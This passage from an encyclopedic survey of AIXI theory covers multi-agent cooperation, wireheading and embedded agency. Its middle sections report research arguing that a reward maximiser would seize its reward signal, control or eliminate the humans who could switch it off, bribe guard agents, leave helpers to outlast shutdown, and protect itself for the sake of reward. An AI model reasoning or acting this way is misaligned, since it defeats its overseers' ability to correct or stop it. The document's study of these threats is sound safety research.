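Game theorists had studied the general problem in the 1990s under the name "grain of truth". In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who start with beliefs about one another's policies, learn from what they see, and always choose the best reply. They proved that if each player gives some positive probability to the policies the others actually use, the players' predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone.

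In a simple example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player believes that the other will cooperate until a particular round, which may never come, or until its opponent defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other's planned defection seems close enough, and then defect first. This reply is one of the policies the players considered possible, so their beliefs contain a grain of truth. They cooperate forever if both are confident enough that the other will never defect first; otherwise, they end up defecting forever.

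Arranging this for a general agent is much harder. Suppose someone adds AIXI to AIXI's own list of possible opponents. The best reply to the longer list is a different policy that isn't on the list. Adding that policy changes the best reply again. Each enlarged agent can understand weaker agents but not equally powerful ones.

AIXI-tl is better off than environment-bounded AIXI in one respect, because the universal prior gives some weight to worlds that contain its copy, even though no candidate has time to run them. Environment-bounded AIXI has no hypothesis that contains its own copy, since such a world would exceed the time limit.

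### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined a version of AIXI that can consider hypotheses containing agents as powerful as itself. They gave both the agent and its possible worlds access to a reflective oracle, which Kim and Lee later used for AIQI. A program can query the oracle about any program that uses it, including itself, to find out whether that program prints 1 with a probability greater than *p*.

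A reflective oracle avoids contradiction on such questions by answering at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. For example, a program might ask whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. A definite yes would make the program print 0 and a definite no would make it print 1, so either answer would be false. The oracle instead answers yes half of the time. The program then prints 1 half of the time, which puts the probability exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random.

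With a reflective oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include worlds that contain a copy of it, because the agent and those worlds are equally hard to compute. The oracle's randomness also gives sensible results in games that have no stable pair of fixed moves. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Two agents with a reflective oracle can each show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

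In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, an accurate model of the copy corrects the agent's predictions without changing its decision. Each agent can now find the true probability *p* that the other will cooperate, but its expected reward is still 3*p* for cooperating and 1 + 4*p* for defecting. Both therefore defect, the oracle returns a *p* of 0, and each earns 1. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium in a single game, since either player could raise its reward from 3 to 5 by defecting alone.

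More outcomes are possible when the game is repeated. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used a reflective oracle to construct a large class of policies and worlds in which every agent has a "grain of truth" about the others, meaning that it gives their actual policies some probability. Ordinary AIXI-style agents may still fail to reach equilibrium there, because a dogmatic prior can discourage them from exploring. They therefore used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. They proved that such agents get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, even if they begin without knowing the game or one another's policies.

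That result does not guarantee cooperation either. The endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has many equilibria, including permanent cooperation and permanent defection. In another, one player always cooperates while the other cooperates only 70% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first averages 2.1 and the second 3.6. Both accept this if any departure from the pattern would trigger permanent defection and reduce their average payoffs to 1. Even exact copies, which must treat each other equally, could settle on permanent defection.

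### Cooperation by proof

Players can cooperate in a single round if they can read each other's code. But if each program simulates the other before responding, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever moves. A program could avoid this regress by cooperating only with opponents whose code is identical to its own, but then a trivial difference, such as an extra blank line, would prevent cooperation.

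LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, replaced simulation with proof. One of their programs, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what can be proved about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for any statement X, it can also prove X.

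Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If X is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and so will cooperate, which makes X true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Their code may differ, as long as both follow the rule. LaVictoire and colleagues also described a more cautious program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against opponents that would cooperate with anyone.

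AIXI-tl also has a theorem prover, but uses it to check estimates of reward. A program like FairBot could be one of its candidates, but if that candidate proved that the opponent would cooperate, a rival candidate could use the same fact to prove a higher estimate for defecting and win the vote. An opponent that could establish that AIXI-tl works this way would have no reason to cooperate with it.

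### Agents that predict their own actions

In November 2025 a group that included Hutter published a theory of embedded universal prediction that changes the part of AIXI responsible for the defection. The new kind of agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe with the agent inside it. The agent is uncertain about what it will do, so it can learn about its universe from its own behavior.

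An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions, but keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. It uses the predictions to avoid most of the planning that AIXI does, and its behavior converges on AIXI's. The new theory combines the two kinds of belief. A hypothesis can then include the fact that the agent and its opponent run the same program and therefore take the same actions.

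For example, suppose an agent gives 80% probability to universes in which both players run the same program and 20% to universes in which the opponent tosses a coin, and has no idea which move the shared program will produce. Whichever move the agent makes, it should expect the opponent to make the same one with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. This is the second calculation, and the agent reaches it without assuming that the opponent can see its move.

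The group showed that agents that predict their own behaviour can cooperate in new ways that are unavailable to agents that treat themselves as separate from the world, and proposed new notions of equilibrium to describe this cooperation. In the idealised version, which starts from Solomonoff's prior, the agents can predict each other consistently even though each is predicting an agent that is also predicting it. Reflective AIXI can do this too, but it does not treat its own choice as evidence about the other player. Wyeth and Hutter examined a related agent in 2025, but they were studying how an agent might understand that it has a body.

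Under the new theory, whether the agent cooperates still depends on how similar it believes it is to its opponent, and a history of defection may keep it from cooperating. Suppose it has defected against its copy a thousand times and now considers cooperating. Its cooperation could mean that the shared program has changed its move, in which case the copy cooperates too, or that a fault has affected this agent alone. If the fault is nine times as likely, the copy will cooperate with a probability of only 0.1, and cooperating is worth 0.3. Defecting as usual is worth about 1, so the agent continues to defect. As with the mirror hypothesis, it might find a single experiment worthwhile if enough rounds remained.

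## Would AIXI seize control of its own reward?

AIXI maximises its reward regardless of what the reward stands for, so it would take control of the reward signal if it had learned what produces the signal, expected a good enough chance of success, and had enough time left to benefit. Researchers use the term wireheading for an agent raising its reward signal directly instead of doing what its designers wanted to encourage. In 2005 Hutter thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward signal, but he later co-wrote papers that argue the opposite. Other researchers have tried giving AIXI a different goal, but each attempt leaves a hard problem to solve.

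### Wei Dai's objection

In Hutter's model, a process in the environment judges what the agent has done and sends it a reward. Replying to Hutter in April 2002, Dai argued that unless this process is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find weaknesses in it and collect rewards without achieving anything real. Dai gave drug abusers as an example of the same problem. Assuming that the environment contains a clever enough evaluator would not help, because somebody would still have to explain how that evaluator works.

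Dai's message describes an agent that outwits its examiner. Such an agent could be harmless, and Dai did not predict that AIXI would seize power or hurt anyone. As a remedy, Dai suggested moving the evaluation into the agent and giving it goals about the state of the environment, including parts it would never observe. People have such goals, since they care about what happens after they die. Dai expected this to be very difficult because there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs. Dai later recalled that Hutter did not reply.

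### From cheating to takeover

Suppose a teacher rewards AIXI by pressing a key. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that one of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so AIXI will probably come to give it more weight than the others. AIXI can then compare pleasing the teacher with getting the key pressed in some other way.

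The teacher would presumably object, and might take the keyboard away or switch the machine off. A plan that secures the reward for a long time therefore has to stop people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI will find and carry out such a plan if one exists. They do not assume that AIXI is hostile to people or wants power for its own sake.

Whether the plan is worthwhile depends on AIXI's horizon. Suppose an obedient AIXI earns 0.9 per cycle, and seizing the key takes 1,000 cycles without reward, after which it earns 1 per cycle. If success is certain, seizing the key yields more reward only when more than 10,000 cycles remain. With a million cycles left, obedience earns 900,000 and a successful takeover earns 999,000, so AIXI would accept an almost 10% risk of ending up with nothing.

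The argument that AIXI would seize control of its reward assumes that it would learn what doing so would bring. Hutter's convergence theorem covers only events that actually happen, so AIXI may stay wrong about the results of an attempt it never makes. A dogmatic prior could also make it expect zero reward forever if it tried. These are reasons to doubt that every version of AIXI would seize control, but a designer could hardly rely on the agent's ignorance for safety.

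### Hutter's answer in 2005

In his 2005 book on universal AI, Hutter accepted that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He considered this a general social problem that successful AI would cause, with "nothing specifically to do with AIXI". Where there were no people to manipulate, for example because the reward served the agent's survival, AIXI might hack directly into its reward signal. But Hutter thought it would probably resist because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

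The comparison to drug use is weak because drugs damage the user's health and judgment, whereas an agent that fixes its reward at the maximum can still reason as well as before and can use that ability to protect itself and its reward. For example, a robot whose reward is the reading on its battery gauge could jam the gauge at "full". If it then let the battery run down, the rewards would soon stop, and AIXI would avoid this plan if it foresaw the result. But it could also jam the gauge and keep recharging, so Hutter's argument rules out wireheading only when it would cut off the agent's future rewards.

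Hutter apparently still considered the question partly open. According to one account of a talk at a 2010 conference, he said he could prove in some cases, but not all, that AIXI would not wirehead.

### A disputed concession

In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter, after some discussion with people from the Singularity Institute, had realised that AIXI "would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". Yudkowsky meant this partly as praise, since Hutter had defined his agent precisely enough to make the problem visible. When a reader who knew Hutter slightly asked him about it, Hutter replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

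Yudkowsky encouraged the reader to publish the exchange. He suggested that Hutter tended to become unconvinced of things and need convincing again, and that people often believe they have always held their present opinions. He also allowed that he might have misremembered and passed the false memory to a colleague, Carl Shulman. But Shulman had described overhearing Yudkowsky talking with Schmidhuber, not Hutter. Yudkowsky did believe he remembered Hutter responding to the concern with an equation for a variant of AIXI that gave the future very little weight. It would stay in its box pressing its button unless it predicted a disturbance within about five seconds.

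The exchange includes no record of the original conversation, so readers cannot tell from it who was right. Hutter later co-wrote the 2021 paper that describes AIXI as taking over to control its reward. In a 2022 article for The Decoder, he and Michael Cohen wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That is close to what Yudkowsky had attributed to him, but it is not evidence of what he said ten years earlier.

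### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They divided the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that everything passes through before reaching the agent's senses. Each action combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a program that controls how the box alters the agent's next observation. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already explored enough to believe the box probably exists.

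They compared four agents built on the same plan as AIXI but with different goals:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Total reward | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged from its observations | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
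| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement learning agent, the argument is a short calculation. Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

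$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The agent needs to be about 67% sure of the box if honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, and about 91% sure if it brings 0.9.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing lasting from the box because the box can only show it the output of a program the agent wrote. To learn about the complicated inner environment, the agent has to let real observations through.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the agent's program only with a simple one that sets its reward to 0. The box supplies a reward of 1 in every cycle, so the agent can lose reward only if its code is replaced. Ring and Orseau argued that the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. This supports the reply to Hutter's comparison with drugs, because wireheading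 here gives the agent a reason to protect itself. The result applies to an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau presented their claims as "statements" with "arguments", not theorems with proofs.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the most suitable basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent behaves as specified, but the specification doesn't include human welfare. It would value people only as a source of information, and might learn more from a destructive experiment than from leaving them alone.

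*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, includes a small grid world with one tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest usable number, about 10<sup>16</sup>. It illustrates why wireheading is the rational choice for a reward maximiser, but the designers added the tile deliberately, so it is not evidence about how easily an agent would find a way to wirehead elsewhere.

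### Goals about the world instead of the signal

One response, which Dai suggested, is to define the goal in terms of the environment's state. An early proposal on a web forum replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function, which scores the whole history of actions and percepts. This lets designers penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent still has an incentive to exploit any form of tampering they forget to penalise.

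In 2012 Alex Mennen proposed a version that scores the hypothetical worlds themselves, by moving the score inside the equation's sum over programs:

$$\sum_{q} u(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *q* runs over the programs that fit the percepts, as before, and the utility function *u* replaces the total reward. Suppose two programs give the agent the same percepts of a healthy patient. In one, the patient has recovered, and in the other, the agent has put a photograph in front of its camera. A reward maximiser values them equally, but *u* can give the second a score of 0.

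The drawback is that somebody has to write *u*. It must accept any program and find the things that matter in it, even though one program may represent the patient as atoms and another in terms no human has thought of. Mennen's formula doesn't specify how to do this, which is the theoretical gap Dai had pointed out.

An unlimited future creates a separate problem. In Mennen's example, the agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/*n* if it first takes a certain action in cycle *n*, and 0 if it never does. Acting one cycle later always gives a higher utility, so the agent waits forever and gets 0. Mennen avoided this by requiring that when sequences of actions approach a limit, their utilities approach the utility of that limit.

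In 2003 Hibbard had trusted an intelligent learner to look beyond crude signals of happiness, but he too came to treat self-delusion as a technical problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argues that "model-based" utility functions avoid it. The agent learns a model of its environment and applies the utility function to the state of that model, not to its raw observations. Jamming a sensor then brings no benefit, because the agent's model includes the jamming.

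Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found Hibbard's argument convincing but identified two drawbacks. Designers have to specify the utility function by hand, which is hard for a goal such as making people happy. They also have to write it in terms of the agent's internal representation, which may be as opaque as a neural network. Everitt and Hutter added that the environment's state includes the agent's sensors, so a badly chosen function of the state can still reward tampering, as in the extreme case of "whatever my reward sensor reports". Their proof that a utility agent has no incentive to tamper applies only if the function ignores the state of the sensors.

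An agent that tries to maximize people's satisfaction could also do so by changing the people. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes a utility function that scores the world at one time by the values people hold at another. For example, it might score conditions in 2050 by the values people held in 2030, so that changing their values in 2040 would not improve the score.

Wyeth and Hutter's general theory includes Mennen's and Hibbard's utility functions as special cases. It shows how to define optimal policies for them, but the designer must still choose the goal.

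### Learning the goal

If designers can't write the utility function, the agent might learn it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that are uncertain about their own utility function. LessWrong's *Value learning* compares Dewey's agent to AIXI, since it considers all possible utility functions and weights them by probability. It rates an action *a* by

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

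where *h* is a complete history up to the horizon. The agent scores each possible future with the utility functions it would then consider likely, not with its present guess.

In an example from the forum post *Value learners & wireheading*, a drone has to bring someone a sandwich and assigns equal probability to the person being at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery scores 1 and finding out where the person is subtracts 0.1. If the drone scores each future by its present mixture of goals, delivering to either place scores 0.5 and finding out first lowers that to 0.4, so it doesn't ask. If it scores each future by what it would know by then, finding out first gives an expected score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it asks.

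The post points out that once the probabilities *P*(*u* | *h*) are fixed, the formula's inner sum is just one complicated utility function of the history, so the designer still has to specify what counts as evidence about the right goal. If that evidence comes from people, the agent may try to influence them. The post suggests asking whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrote human brains. One way to remove the incentive is to have the agent predict changes in its goal using a model in which its actions cannot affect what people tell it, although this model may be false.

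Approximation brings back a similar problem. An agent that looks only *N* steps ahead will disagree with its future self, which will look *N* steps ahead from a later point. This gives the agent a reason to change or restrict its future self, even though both started with the same goal.

Everitt and Hutter tried to combine value learning with the convenience of rewards. In value reinforcement learning, their scheme, a reward is evidence about an unknown true utility function. But they proved that an agent that simply maximises expected utility under its updated beliefs still makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser, because it can manufacture evidence for a goal that is easy to satisfy.

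In their chess example, the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and jams its reward sensor at 1, the evidence will point entirely to the second function. The agent will then value its loss at 1, so it prefers this plan to playing properly.

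Everitt and Hutter propose restricting the agent's actions. The agent can predict a reward from everything it knows about the world, including its sensors, or from its beliefs about the true utility function alone, and it may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. In the example, this rules out jamming the sensor, because the first method predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while the second gives it a probability of only 1/3 after a loss. The agent can still learn from what it observes. Similarly, deciding to look in a fridge tells a person nothing about the milk, but seeing the milk does. Jamming the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes, which guarantees the sight of milk whether or not the fridge contains any.

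With this restriction, the agent values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it avoids losing. Everitt and Hutter proved that, in general, it evaluates each outcome by its existing beliefs about the goal and therefore has no incentive to manufacture evidence. They also tested a toy version with 20 states and a reward sensor that could be accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The ordinary agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most experimental settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

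The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. In the toy version, two well-chosen states with sensors known to be accurate were enough to meet this requirement for 10 utility functions. Everitt and Hutter left open how to meet it for AIXI's unlimited range of hypotheses. Their restriction also does not prevent tampering by accident or by someone else, and it does not help if the agent gives much weight to utility functions that value the sensor reading itself.

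### Six assumptions about advanced agents

In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the takeover argument beyond AIXI in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explained it with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer gives it to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that its past rewards equal either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit all the data so far.

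The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will conclude that what the camera sees determines the reward. Its best plan is then to control what the camera sees for as long as possible.

The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen (2022) defends them one by one in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The exceptions in the table come from that essay and the interview.

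| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | Agents that are deliberately pessimistic or stay close to imitating people |
| It has no strong initial bias against the camera explanation | A chess program that has only ever encountered chessboards |
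| Testing the explanations is cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | An agent sealed off from the outside world |
| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one whenever winning is possible | AI that never becomes much more capable than people |

AIXI meets the first two assumptions by definition, apart from the effects of a bad universal machine. Whether it meets the third depends on how much longer the camera explanation is than the box explanation. If the camera explanation takes 10 more bits to describe, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Suppose AIXI gives up one unit of reward to run the test, and control of the camera would bring an extra 0.1 per cycle. The test is then worthwhile if more than about 10,000 cycles remain. Each extra bit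 of description roughly doubles that number.

Alex Turner and others object that reward is a tool for selecting an agent's behavior and need not become something the agent pursues. A breeder can keep the dogs that perform best without the dogs knowing they are in a competition. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what raises the score and then pursue it. This shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue a score, but it is less clear that it would do so in every other setting. Cohen argues that it would find the strategy useful elsewhere too. Turner's objection does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI's equation explicitly maximizes predicted reward.

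The interviewers asked why an agent would take over the world when it could simply alter its own memory. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so to keep its reward it would have to control them too. The agent would also never consider its reward safe enough. If it could use more resources to reduce the chance of losing that reward from one in a million to one in ten million, for example by defending against comets, it would. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

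Cohen also doubts that other advanced agents could act as guards. If the guards maximise their own rewards, the agent they are watching can offer them the maximum reward forever in return for not interfering. An off switch could also fail if the agent has set up a helper to continue the plan after it is switched off.

In an essay, Cohen estimates that humanity has at most a 61% chance of surviving dangerously advanced AI, using numbers meant to favor survival. The figure is the sum of the chances of several ways to avoid disaster, such as effective laws or widespread use of designs that violate one of the argument's assumptions. These chances are personal judgments, and the argument for expecting wireheading does not depend on them.

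Researchers have also tried to block tampering by changing how an agent uses its reward function, the rule that turns observations into rewards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguished tampering with this rule from tampering with the information it receives, and proposed design principles to prevent each. Cohen considers tampering with the rule a false problem for an agent that plans with a model and already knows the rule. In Cohen's view, the 2019 paper's solution to tampering with the information works only if designers can give the agent a perfect model of the world, which they cannot do outside simple settings.

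Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed their own agent, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), so that the assumption that it can take over in time does not hold. BoMAI shares a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. Anything the agent does to the outside world can therefore take effect only after its last reward for that episode, so it gains nothing by seeking power there.

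BoMAI sometimes hands an entire episode to a human mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Cohen and colleagues proved that it eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it hands over an episode falls to zero. The safety result also holds only eventually, and it requires a further assumption about which models of the world the agent comes to prefer. BoMAI is as impractical to compute as other agents of this kind. Its design removes the incentive to control the outside world but not the incentive to manipulate the operator inside the room.

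## Can AIXI understand that it has a body and can die?

AIXI can represent a world in which a robot carries out its actions and its rewards stop when the robot is smashed, but it cannot represent that its own thinking happens in the robot's processor. Yudkowsky concluded that such an agent would eventually destroy itself. Nobody has proved this, and whether it is true depends partly on technical details, such as how AIXI values futures in which its percepts stop and whether its rewards are positive or negative.

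### The boundary in the equation

The Cartesian boundary appears in the condition under the last sum of AIXI's equation, *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1</sub> … *a*<sub>m</sub>) = *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> … *o*<sub>m</sub>*r*<sub>m</sub>. A world program *q* takes the agent's actions as input and doesn't have to produce them. The actions come from the maximisations further left, and the equation assumes that the agent keeps maximising in every cycle up to the horizon. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but doesn't imagine that the game is simulating the player.

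A world program can still describe the hardware in detail. It might contain a robot with a camera, a motor and a processor, and predict that crushing the camera turns the picture black. It might also give one action the effect of another from cycle 718 onwards, as if someone had swapped two wires. But no program can stop the maximising itself, so the equation still supplies a best next action even after the robot's processor is destroyed.

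AIXI-tl has the same limitation. It is computable, so some world programs contain a computer that runs it. But those programs take AIXI-tl's actions as input from outside, so the computer inside them is a separate machine that happens to behave the same way.

### The anvil

In a blog comment, Yudkowsky replied to someone who thought that AIXI-tl would be a working AI if it had enough computing time. He wrote that AIXI and AIXI-tl would each eventually drop an anvil on themselves "just to see what happens", to test some hypothesis that this would be rewarding, because neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing its own computation. He added that the mathematics of AIXI assumes the agent can always recover what it loses. Some performance guarantees need that assumption, but the equation does not, since its programs include worlds with permanent losses.

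The anvil argument claims that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction, cannot learn to avoid it, and would bring it about. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. For example, people who believe in an immortal soul may have a mistaken idea of death and still keep away from cliffs. Hutter has reportedly used this comparison to argue that AIXI would not drop the anvil.

A small calculation shows what the last claim requires. Suppose AIXI earns 0.5 per cycle and the maximum is 1. It gives a share *g* of the weight to worlds in which dropping the anvil raises its reward to 1 for good, and a share *d* to worlds in which the reward falls to 0 for good. In the remaining worlds nothing changes. Dropping the anvil then gains 0.5 per cycle with probability *g* and loses 0.5 with probability *d*, so AIXI does it only if

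$$g > d$$

If AIXI already earns 0.9 per cycle, *g* has to be more than nine times *d*. In the earlier examples of exploration, a small chance of a gain was enough because the agent could go back to its old behavior after a failed test, but here it cannot. An agent that believed itself indestructible would still need a reason to pick up the anvil.

### Bensinger's dialogue

Bensinger (2014) makes the fullest case against AIXI on this point in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Rob, who represents the view Bensinger shared with Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. An earlier essay by Bensinger listed three symptoms of the Cartesian boundary: AIXI behaves as if it were immortal, pursues only its reward signal, and assigns no value to improving its own hardware.

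Rob's argument about immortality depends on program length. Xia suggests giving the world programs a special symbol for death, or letting them halt. Rob replies that adding such a rule makes a program longer, and that an agent that has never died has no evidence to offset the extra length. A shorter program will always fit the same past and predict more of the same. For AIXI, predicting death would be like predicting the word "pineapple" after a long series of numbers. Rob concedes that the series 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 might lead AIXI to expect 2 and then endless zeros, but he thinks it very unlikely that a long and varied life would lead it to expect endless zeros just before a fall.

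This is a good reason to expect *d* to be small when death is an exception added to the rules. But a world that rewards the agent for dropping an anvil also needs extra bits, so *g* should be small for the same reason. AIXI may also predict a loss without any special rule. If it has learned that its pictures come from a camera and its rewards from a radio receiver, it can use ordinary physics to predict roughly what an anvil would do to both. It is less clear what a program would read from the wreckage afterwards. Bensinger argued in an earlier essay that meaningless output would be a simpler prediction than a permanent blank.

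Rob also argues that people learn about death by watching others die, because they see themselves as similar to those others. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI can also watch others die, but it cannot draw conclusions about its own computation from a twin's. It might even expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body is gone. Rob compares this to people who think that brain damage harms the mind but that death sets it free.

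A commenter on the dialogue proposed a harder case for Bensinger, in which a single AIXI runs on several machines in different places, all sharing their data. Whenever someone destroys one machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that place, and it can observe this repeatedly and survive. Another commenter doubted that the agent would care about losing access to one place. It would care if it earned less reward as a result, and it would then have direct evidence for *d*, although it would still have to extend the pattern to its last machine. Bensinger accepted in the comments that if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one, the criticism would be "very wrong".

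### Training by small punishments

Xia's most practical suggestion is to lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a volcano. AIXI would then avoid danger without having to understand death. Rob replies that some dangers give no warning. Trainers can keep a medical-research robot away from cliffs, but a mountain-rescue robot has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal.

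Punishing AIXI as a warning would teach it only what its trainers consider dangerous. If it expected them to overlook some unusual threat, it would expect no punishment and would ignore the threat. It would also learn to fear only small, temporary losses. If it suspected a large reward lay at the bottom of a cliff, a few mild punishments at the top might not stop it from jumping. Rob thinks the threatened punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and fear of it might then dominate AIXI's behavior.

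AIXI can also notice that the punishments come from people. It sees a hand move towards the button before each one, so it has good reason to test whether the edge is safe when nobody is there. The test will show that the punishments have stopped. Xia's more extreme proposal is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Rob answers that a false belief strong enough to prevent all testing would probably distort AIXI's other beliefs.

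These objections show that punishment is a poor substitute for understanding, but punishment might still work if a trainer used it often enough, and in varied enough situations, for AIXI to learn what is actually dangerous.

### What any learner has to survive

Three AIXI researchers commented on drafts of Bensinger's essays, and Bensinger published their comments anonymously. One saw no real difference between the end of all percepts and a permanent black picture with a fixed reward. AIXI considers every computable version of that future. It also considers worlds in which damage to the chip changes the agent's actions in a computable way. AIXI might drop the anvil before learning that this is bad, the researcher wrote, but the same "applies to any learning agent including humans".

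The researcher thought that trainers could treat AIXI somewhat like a child, teaching it to avoid dangerous things and later to do some of them safely. AIXI might be easier to raise than a teenager, because it explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. But the researcher added that controlling the reward might be very hard over a long period.

Bensinger had argued that one explanation for why people don't drop anvils on their heads is that they correctly understand themselves as physical things. There is evidence for another explanation, that pain and supervision keep them from doing so. A parent replied to Bensinger that their children would have been maimed or killed by that kind of mistake without constant supervision. Another commenter later pointed out that people who cannot feel pain do injure themselves severely, and sometimes die after jumping off a roof to impress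 their friends. Pain and supervision can both be part of a reward signal. But the researcher's reply doesn't fully address Bensinger's point about learning from other people's deaths, which lets humans avoid many dangers they have never experienced or been punished for approaching.

### Missing probability as death

Someone who later replied to Yudkowsky's comment wrote that they had never seen anyone argue the anvil problem rigorously. They said nobody can assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, "but that is not a proof that it ...". They also pointed out that the universal prior is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. The shortfall can represent the chance that there will be no next percept.

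This answers one of Rob's objections, because AIXI has hypotheses that end without anyone adding a death symbol. The answer does not apply to the original infinite-horizon definition, which ignores futures that end.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, developed this idea into a theory. They defined the probability of death after a given history and action as

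$$L = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid \text{history}, \text{action})$$

where *e* runs over the possible next percepts and ν is the world. If the percepts have a total probability of 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying in this cycle. They proved that a reward maximiser behaves exactly as if death were a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 forever. Nobody chose this value of 0. It follows from the fact that a future without percepts adds nothing to the sum.

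In most reinforcement learning, subtracting the same number from every reward makes no difference to the agent's behavior. Here it can reverse the agent's attitude to death, because the value of death stays at 0 while everything else moves. Suppose an agent can die now or live for ten more cycles and earn 0.6 in each. The second row of the table subtracts 1 from every reward:

| Range of rewards | Value of living | Value of dying | Choice |
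|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 | Live |
| −1 to 0 | 10 × (−0.4) = −4 | 0 | Die |

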